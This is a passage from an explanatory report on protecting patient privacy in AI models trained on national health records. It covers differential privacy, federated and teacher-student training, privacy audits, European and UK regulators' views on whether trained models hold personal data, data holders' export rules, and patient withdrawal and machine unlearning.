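A model trained on national records could lose less accuracy to differential privacy than one trained on a smaller dataset, because more patients contribute to each pattern. Starting from a model already trained on other data can also reduce the loss, and *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) finds that for medical images the choice of that data matters more than how the earlier model was trained. Public collections of coded life histories are scarce, though. A developer could start with the records of consenting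 volunteers, but the privacy guarantee would not cover those volunteers.

### The nearest national example

No national-scale health-record model appears to have been trained with differential privacy. The closest case is a much simpler set of synthetic records, based on about 166,000 births in 2014, which Israel's Ministry of Health published in February 2024. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed the release with the ministry, using ε = 9.98. Each record has only six fields, such as the mother's age band and the baby's weight, compared with about 175 events per person in Foresight's data.

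At ε = 9.98, the differential privacy guarantee rules out almost no attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of outsiders as being in the data. Hod and Canetti argue that this ε still protects people against realistic attackers and is in the middle of the range for past releases. The guarantee also covers only the risk that the release itself adds. Israel had already published other statistics about the same births without differential privacy, as *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out.

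The project shows that a health ministry can adopt the method. Officials rejected a plan to publish only protected tables because they wanted rows that researchers could analyse. They also insisted that no row be unique, even though the rows were synthetic and the mathematics did not require it.

### Federated training

In federated training, each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. This leaves fewer copies of the data, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct records from the changes. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* describes a partial remedy called secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the hospitals' combined changes.

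Neither measure protects the finished model, so developers would still need to add differential privacy. Federated training is therefore most useful where hospitals can't or won't pool their records. It is less useful in Denmark or England, where national bodies already hold the data.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic records are not automatically private, because the model that generates them may have memorized real ones. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks a brain-scan generator for an ordinary image and receives a near-copy of a real patient's scan. Filters can block outputs that closely match the training data, but the memorized information stays in the model, and persistent users may get around them.

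Training the generator with differential privacy solves this problem, since anything made from its output has the same guarantee. However, the synthetic data can be much less useful. Dufour and Duncan trained a classifier on private synthetic notes, and its F1 stayed at about 0.22 however much they relaxed the protection, so the poor quality of the notes was probably the main limit. Hod and Canetti also cite a proof that no efficient method can, in general, produce private synthetic data that are accurate for every statistic, or even for every pair of fields. A synthetic national dataset would have to be designed for particular questions, which undermines the idea of using it as a general substitute for the real records.

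### Teaching a second model

Another approach is to keep the model trained on patients' records private and release a second model that was not trained on them. Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, trained a "teacher" model on notes and scan reports from a Boston cancer centre. The teacher then labelled de-identified documents from MIMIC-IV, a dataset available to approved researchers, and a "student" model was trained to predict those labels. On scan reports from a New York cancer centre, the student had an AUC above 0.90 for every outcome, including whether the cancer had spread to the brain.

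The privacy test was much less convincing. Kehl and colleagues deliberately overfitted a teacher model to 100 notes, then trained an attack to tell these notes from 100 others. The attack's AUC was 0.71 on the teacher and 0.55 on the student, but the 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.59 to 0.82 and 0.43 to 0.66, overlap because the test used only 80 notes. The student had also failed to learn from the overfitted teacher and always gave the same answer, which reveals nothing about patients but makes the model useless. Kehl and colleagues did not test the attack on the students that worked.

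With this method, the student is still much less likely to copy text from patients' notes, because it never reads them. But the teacher's labels may pass on some information about the patients it was trained on, and the method doesn't limit how much. Kehl and colleagues warn that the risk could be greater for models that generate text than for those that label it. A health-record model generates medical histories, so its risk would be closer to that of a text-generating model.

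A version called PATE adds a formal privacy limit. Developers divide the patients among many teachers, which vote on each label, and add noise to the vote count before the student sees the winning label. Anna's record can change only one teacher's vote, and the noise hides that change. Dufour and Duncan tried a related method, using two teachers trained with differential privacy. Their student beat a model trained privately on the notes themselves at ε = 4 and 6, and at ε = 6 the F1 scores were 0.33 and 0.30. At ε = 2 the student did worse than that model because the two teachers had to share the privacy allowance.

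### How proofs and tests check each other

A proof sets an upper limit on what a model can leak, and an audit sets a lower limit that can be far below it. For Dufour and Duncan's model with ε = 6, the proof allows an attacker to identify up to 99.8 percent of training-set members at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but the attacks they ran did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51.

They conclude that within this range, adding some noise matters more than the exact value of ε. A simpler explanation is that their attack, which scored only 0.57 on the unprotected model, was too weak to detect a difference. Their result is therefore poor evidence for choosing a large ε.

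An audit can show that a claimed guarantee is wrong. If an attack identifies 20 percent of members while wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-members, then, ignoring sampling error and δ, e^ε must be at least 20, so ε must be at least about 3. A developer who claimed ε = 1 would have made a mistake in the code, the calculation or the unit of protection. Canaries suit this test well because auditors know which ones they planted.

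Mistakes in applying differential privacy do happen. After the Israeli release, Hod and Canetti identified improvements that included correcting a wrong figure for how far one record could change the result of a quality check. That figure determines how much noise the check needs. In one of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' experiments, the training method made each image's effect depend on the others in its batch, so the usual privacy proof did not apply.

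An audit cannot easily find steps that the privacy proof left out. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' guarantee covers only the last stage of training, not the earlier training of their starting model or the records they used to compare versions. Hod and Canetti avoided this gap by applying differential privacy to every step that used the real birth records, including choosing the settings and checking the quality of the result.

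For a national model, the developer should report patient-level ε and δ, list every step that used patients' records, and let an outside auditor attack a copy trained with canaries (test records planted to detect leaks). At an ε of 1, even a better attack invented later could not exceed the guaranteed limit on an attack's success, provided the proof and code are correct. At an ε of 8, that limit is so loose that patients would still depend largely on how good the auditor's attacks were.

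## Releasing models, withdrawing data and the legal status of a trained model

Audits and privacy proofs become legally important when a developer wants to take a model out of a secure environment. Data protection law does not apply to an anonymous model, so its developer may share it like other software. If the model contains personal data, everyone who holds a copy needs a legal ground for using it, and patients have rights over it.

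### When a model counts as personal data

In 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous, because their parameters can hold information about people in mathematical form. Authorities therefore have to judge each model separately.

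Some models can never be anonymous, because developers built them to give out information about particular people in the training data. One example is a model that imitates a person's voice. Health-record models have a different aim, so their status depends on how likely two events are:

- Someone extracts a person's data directly from the parameters.
- Someone obtains a person's data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

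The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a trained model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both "insignificant" for any person in the training data. The assessment must take into account every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EU Court of Justice has treated a risk as insignificant when identifying someone would be illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The EDPB sets no numerical limit.

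The test covers any person, so a low average risk is not enough to pass it. Knolle and colleagues' medical classifiers would have trouble passing because attackers could pick out a few patients almost perfectly, even though they did little better than guessing overall.

A model that only a hospital's employees can use faces fewer likely attackers than one that anybody can download, so authorities may accept less testing for it. They should still consider the risk that someone gets hold of the model without permission.

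The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous is hard to apply to a model trained on a whole population. The EDPB wants evidence that the model's outputs do not relate to the people whose data trained it, and it says that details a model infers statistically, even wrong ones, may be personal data. Suppose Anna's record was in the training data. If a doctor enters her history and the model predicts heart disease, the prediction certainly relates to her. Read literally, the test would mean that no national model could be anonymous. A more workable reading would count only what the model reveals because it was trained on her record.

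### Where audit evidence enters the test

An authority that doubts a developer's claim of anonymity would look at four kinds of evidence:

1. **Design:** whether the developer limited the personal data in the training set and used protections such as differential privacy.
2. **Review:** whether anyone checked that the developer carried out the design as planned.
3. **Attack tests:** how many there were, how good they were and how often the developer ran them. They should cover membership inference, hidden attributes and the reconstruction of records.
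4. **Documentation:** who tested the model, when and with what results, and how the number of parameters compares with the amount of data.

None of these settles the question alone. The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Memorization audits are likewise evidence only about the attacks they try. A proof of patient-level differential privacy with a small ε would partly make up for this limit.

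The developer carries the burden of proof. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's duty of accountability. A developer that keeps no record of its tests could therefore be in breach even if its model leaks no personal data.

### Personal data for one holder but not another

On 4 September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. After the collapse of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, the SRB had asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. It replaced respondents' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without telling the respondents that it would.

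The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. They may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to inform the people whose data it had collected, because that duty applies when a controller collects data and depends on whether the controller itself can identify people. The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, which is very closely modelled on the GDPR, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* explains.

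The same reasoning could make a model personal data for its developer but not for a hospital that receives it. NHS England could compare a history generated by Foresight with its own records and identify the patient, but a hospital abroad with no English records probably could not. NHS England might still have to tell patients that it was sending the model abroad.

The ruling would help much less with a model that anyone can download, because Anna's cousin or employer could download it.

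### The UK regulator's position

The ICO is not bound by the EDPB but, like the EDPB, it rejects the idea that models are always anonymous. In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, the ICO describes some models that contain personal data by design and others that contain it by accident.

Two older kinds of model contain patient data by design. A nearest-neighbours model stores the records of its training patients and compares each new patient with the most similar ones. A support vector machine stores the records of the patients closest to the line between two diagnoses. Sharing either model also shares those records, so the ICO treats it as a transfer of personal data.

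A model contains personal data by accident if attackers can recover facts about people in the training data. In the ICO's example, a model recommended doses of a blood-thinning drug, and attackers who had some demographic information about patients used the model to infer their genetic markers. The ICO thinks such attacks reveal more than general patterns would, but Jayaraman and Evans's results suggest that general patterns may explain much of the attacks' success.

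Developers must assess these risks before giving a model to others, and they remain responsible if a client's use of it exposes patients. The ICO considers membership attacks less serious for a model trained on the general population than for one trained on people with dementia or HIV.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, ICO guidance on shared data is similar to the EU court's position that data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The guidance is less clear about whether the sender must tell people about the sharing.

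More detailed British rules are on the way. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that since 12 May 2026 the regulator has had to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Jameson's *Mind the gap* reports that on 8 October the regulator set out expectations for developers of generative models, covering "models and personal data". On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its AI guidance as forthcoming.

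### Models trained unlawfully

If a developer had no legal ground for using the training data, an authority can fine the developer, restrict its work or order it to delete the data concerned. If deleting only that data is impossible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and the EDPB says authorities may consider whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

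What happens to the model afterwards depends on who holds it and whether it is anonymous:

- **The developer keeps a model that contains personal data.** The authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes later use unlawful.
- **Another organisation acquires such a model.** It should have checked where the data came from. A company that bought a model trained on the UK Biobank data listed on Xianyu could hardly say that it had no warning.
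- **The developer makes the model anonymous first.** The GDPR does not apply to the model's use, so the original breach should not make that use unlawful.

The rule on anonymous models gives developers a reason to protect patients properly, but it could also let a developer ignore patients' rights during training and still benefit from the model. The EDPB partly guards against this because authorities can still act against the training itself, so such a developer would risk losing the model as well as paying a fine.

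### What four data holders allow

A data holder can set stricter terms than the law does. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers share trained models with outsiders under certain conditions. Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds the genomes and linked health records of NHS patients, forbids such sharing in its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models*. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which links data from long-running British studies with official records, also forbids it in a policy dated 21 May 2026. In America, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) policy *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) restricts generative models trained on the human genomic and related data that NIH supplies to approved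 researchers.

| Data holder | May a trained model leave? | What else may researchers do? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Yes, unless it can reproduce or imitate participants' records | Keep and license the model's design | Sharing such a model would amount to sharing the data |
| Genomics England | No | Bring in approved models, and take out test statistics and suitable outputs | None given |
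| UK LLC | No | Train models inside, but not bring any in | Disclosure, security, bias and public trust |
| NIH | Only to collaborators who are also approved users | Keep training until the project closes | A generative model may disclose the data |

UK Biobank's policy leaves researchers to judge whether a model could return copies of participants' data, generate equivalent real or synthetic records, or otherwise substitute for the data. The policy specifies no test or outside check. This places a lot of trust in researchers, given that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting the data they had downloaded.

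The wording is nevertheless strict for generative models. Delphi-2M produces synthetic health histories, so the wording, read literally, would bar its developers from giving it to outsiders, even if it protected individuals well. They would have to return its parameters to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other approved researchers. A classifier that only estimates the risk of one disease would meet the terms more easily, although classifiers can also reveal who was in their training data.

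NIH's rule has the same gap, because it covers only generative models. It treats these models' parameters as derived from the data, so researchers may not keep a model after their project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) calls this restriction a temporary pause and asks for ways to stop models memorizing and leaking data. In December 2025, NIH (2025) also proposed new rules for all the research data it controls access to.

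Genomics England will not approve a project that aims to train a model for export. UK LLC goes further and requires a new application, with ethics approval, before an existing project can start using AI. UK LLC also bans researchers from bringing models in. This makes privacy harder to protect, because starting from a model trained on other data can reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy. Both organisations say their policies are under review.

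### Checking a model before it leaves

Staff who check outputs need software to examine a model. The best-known British toolkit is SACRO-ML, which researchers at the University of the West of England and their partners developed for secure environments. It supports three kinds of check:

1. **Settings.** The software warns researchers who choose training settings that make memorization likely.
2. **Structure.** It looks for parts of the model that describe very few people. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into groups by asking yes-or-no questions. If one group contains two patients and both have HIV, the tree reveals the diagnosis of anyone known to fit that group.
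3. **Attacks.** It runs membership and attribute attacks, using the training records and a set of records held out of training, and reports the results to the person deciding on release.

The structural check works well on decision trees because a group of two patients is much like a table cell with a count of two, which checkers already know how to handle. A transformer has no such groups, so the decision to release one depends mainly on the results of attacks against it.

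Strong attacks on large models take a lot of computing time. Repeating Knolle and colleagues' test on Foresight would mean training 200 versions of the model, each on half the patients, which would take more than a year on the original machines. Testers in a secure environment would have to use fewer comparison models, test a smaller copy or rely on canaries.

Ordinary export checks will not work for trained models. A filter that searches outgoing files for participants' rows would pass a file of model parameters, because the file contains no rows.

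### Whether any model should leave

Given these difficulties, a data holder could release findings but not models. It can then withdraw or correct a model, or test it again when someone invents a better attack. Patients who object later can still have some effect on the model.

Outside scientists could still check and reproduce work on a model kept in a controlled environment, which answers one objection to keeping it there. Genomics England's rules allow test statistics to leave without the model, and outside scientists could enter the environment to run it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) has urged NIH to support reproducible AI development within controlled environments.

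The objection about patient care is stronger. A model that predicts cancer helps patients only if doctors can use it, and a research environment is not built to answer a clinic's queries in seconds. One solution is to run the model on a separate secure service. The hospital sends a patient's history and gets back a prediction without holding the parameters. The ICO points out that the provider can then watch for suspicious queries, limit how many each user sends and block accounts. It cannot easily do that once it has handed the model over.

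Hospitals using such a service would have to send identifiable records to a central body every time, and care would depend on the service staying online. An attacker with a hospital login could still query the model. The service is still the better choice for a model that has only passed an audit, because the operator can shut it down if the audit turns out to have missed something. Handing over the model is easier to defend if the developer trained it with strong patient-level differential privacy.

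### What happens when Anna withdraws

Suppose that Anna joined UK Biobank in 2008 and decides to leave. The information leaflet for volunteers offered three levels of withdrawal:

| Level | What UK Biobank stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Writing to her | Research on her data, including new health records |
| No further access | Contact, and collecting new records about her | Research on what it already holds |
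| No further use | Contact, collection and new research on her data and samples | Finished analyses, and a record kept for audit |

If Anna chooses "no further use", UK Biobank destroys her samples and tells researchers to leave her out of future analyses, but it cannot remove her data from finished research. In 2010 that research might have been a published average of thousands of people, while now it could also be a model trained on her data that researchers continue to use.

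Withdrawing from a study differs from the legal right to erasure. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* explains that the right does not apply where an organisation relies on public task as its lawful basis. The ICO thinks that basis is unlikely for training AI, but universities and health services usually rely on it when they work with national records. Anna might therefore have a stronger right against a company that relies on legitimate interests than against a public body. UK Biobank also relies on the public interest, so its promise probably protects her more than the law does.

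Where the right does apply, the research exception is hard to use before training, and the ICO also considers it difficult to justify keeping one person's row in a training dataset. If the developer cannot tell which record is Anna's, she can identify it by supplying details such as her few dated diagnoses, which could also let a stranger identify her.

Deleting Anna's row does not oblige the developer to delete the model unless the model contains her data or lets someone infer them. If the model might do either by accident, the developer may be unable to tell whether her request has any basis unless she produces evidence. Anna cannot realistically do that, since she would need access to the model and the skill to attack it. The ICO also expects developers to check regularly for such leaks, which divides the work more fairly. The EDPB suggests that developers relying on legitimate interests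 could let people report suspected memorization, which the developers would then investigate.

### Removing a person from a trained model

If the model does contain Anna's data, her rights extend to it. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports on a 2024 consultation that drew 28 responses from organisations. Developers mostly argued that retraining was impractical and preferred filters that block certain outputs. Civil society groups answered that a developer who cannot respect people's rights should not use the model. The ICO agreed that filters may not be enough, because the data stay in the model, and said that nobody had given it clear, verifiable evidence of practical measures. In October 2026 it still regarded removing someone from a trained model as an open problem, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents.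 Can you answer?*

Retraining is more practical for health-record models than for large chatbots. NHS England could retrain Foresight every quarter without the records of people who had newly objected, using 16 days of computing a year. Testing each new version before doctors used it would take more work than the retraining. Retraining would not change copies of the model that had already been released.

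Machine unlearning aims to remove a person's influence from a trained model without retraining all of it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. When a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model trained on that patient's record. With 20 equal parts, retraining Foresight would take about five hours instead of four days. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the patients, which would probably make it worse at predicting rare diseases.

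Other methods adjust the finished parameters to approximate a model that never saw Anna's record. These methods need less computation, but their results are harder to check. An auditor could run a membership attack afterwards, but a negative result is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a detectable trace of Anna remains, and the attack finds such traces half the time with almost no false alarms. If the attack finds nothing, the chance that a trace remains falls only to about 33 percent.

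A better test of the method uses canaries, which are random letters that the developer plants in thousands of records. The developer makes the model unlearn half of those records and checks whether it can still guess their letters. This would show whether the method usually works, but not whether it worked for Anna.

An auditor also cannot tell from a model's parameters alone whether a record has been unlearned. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different datasets can produce the same model, so a developer could claim to have unlearned a record without changing anything. They conclude that an auditor has to check the procedure. For a national model, this means keeping a secure log of which records went into each training run, so that an auditor inside the environment can confirm that Anna's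 code is missing from the latest run.

Unlearning can also expose the person it is meant to protect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, compared models before and after a deletion and used the differences to infer whose record had been deleted. Someone who had downloaded the old version of a public model could try the same comparison with the new one. A developer can reduce the risk by removing many people's records at once, or by keeping both versions inside the secure environment.

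Patient-level differential privacy would make unlearning less urgent, but it would not address every reason for withdrawing. If Anna withdrew because she did not want to help an insurer or a particular company, she would object to the model's use even if it revealed nothing about her.
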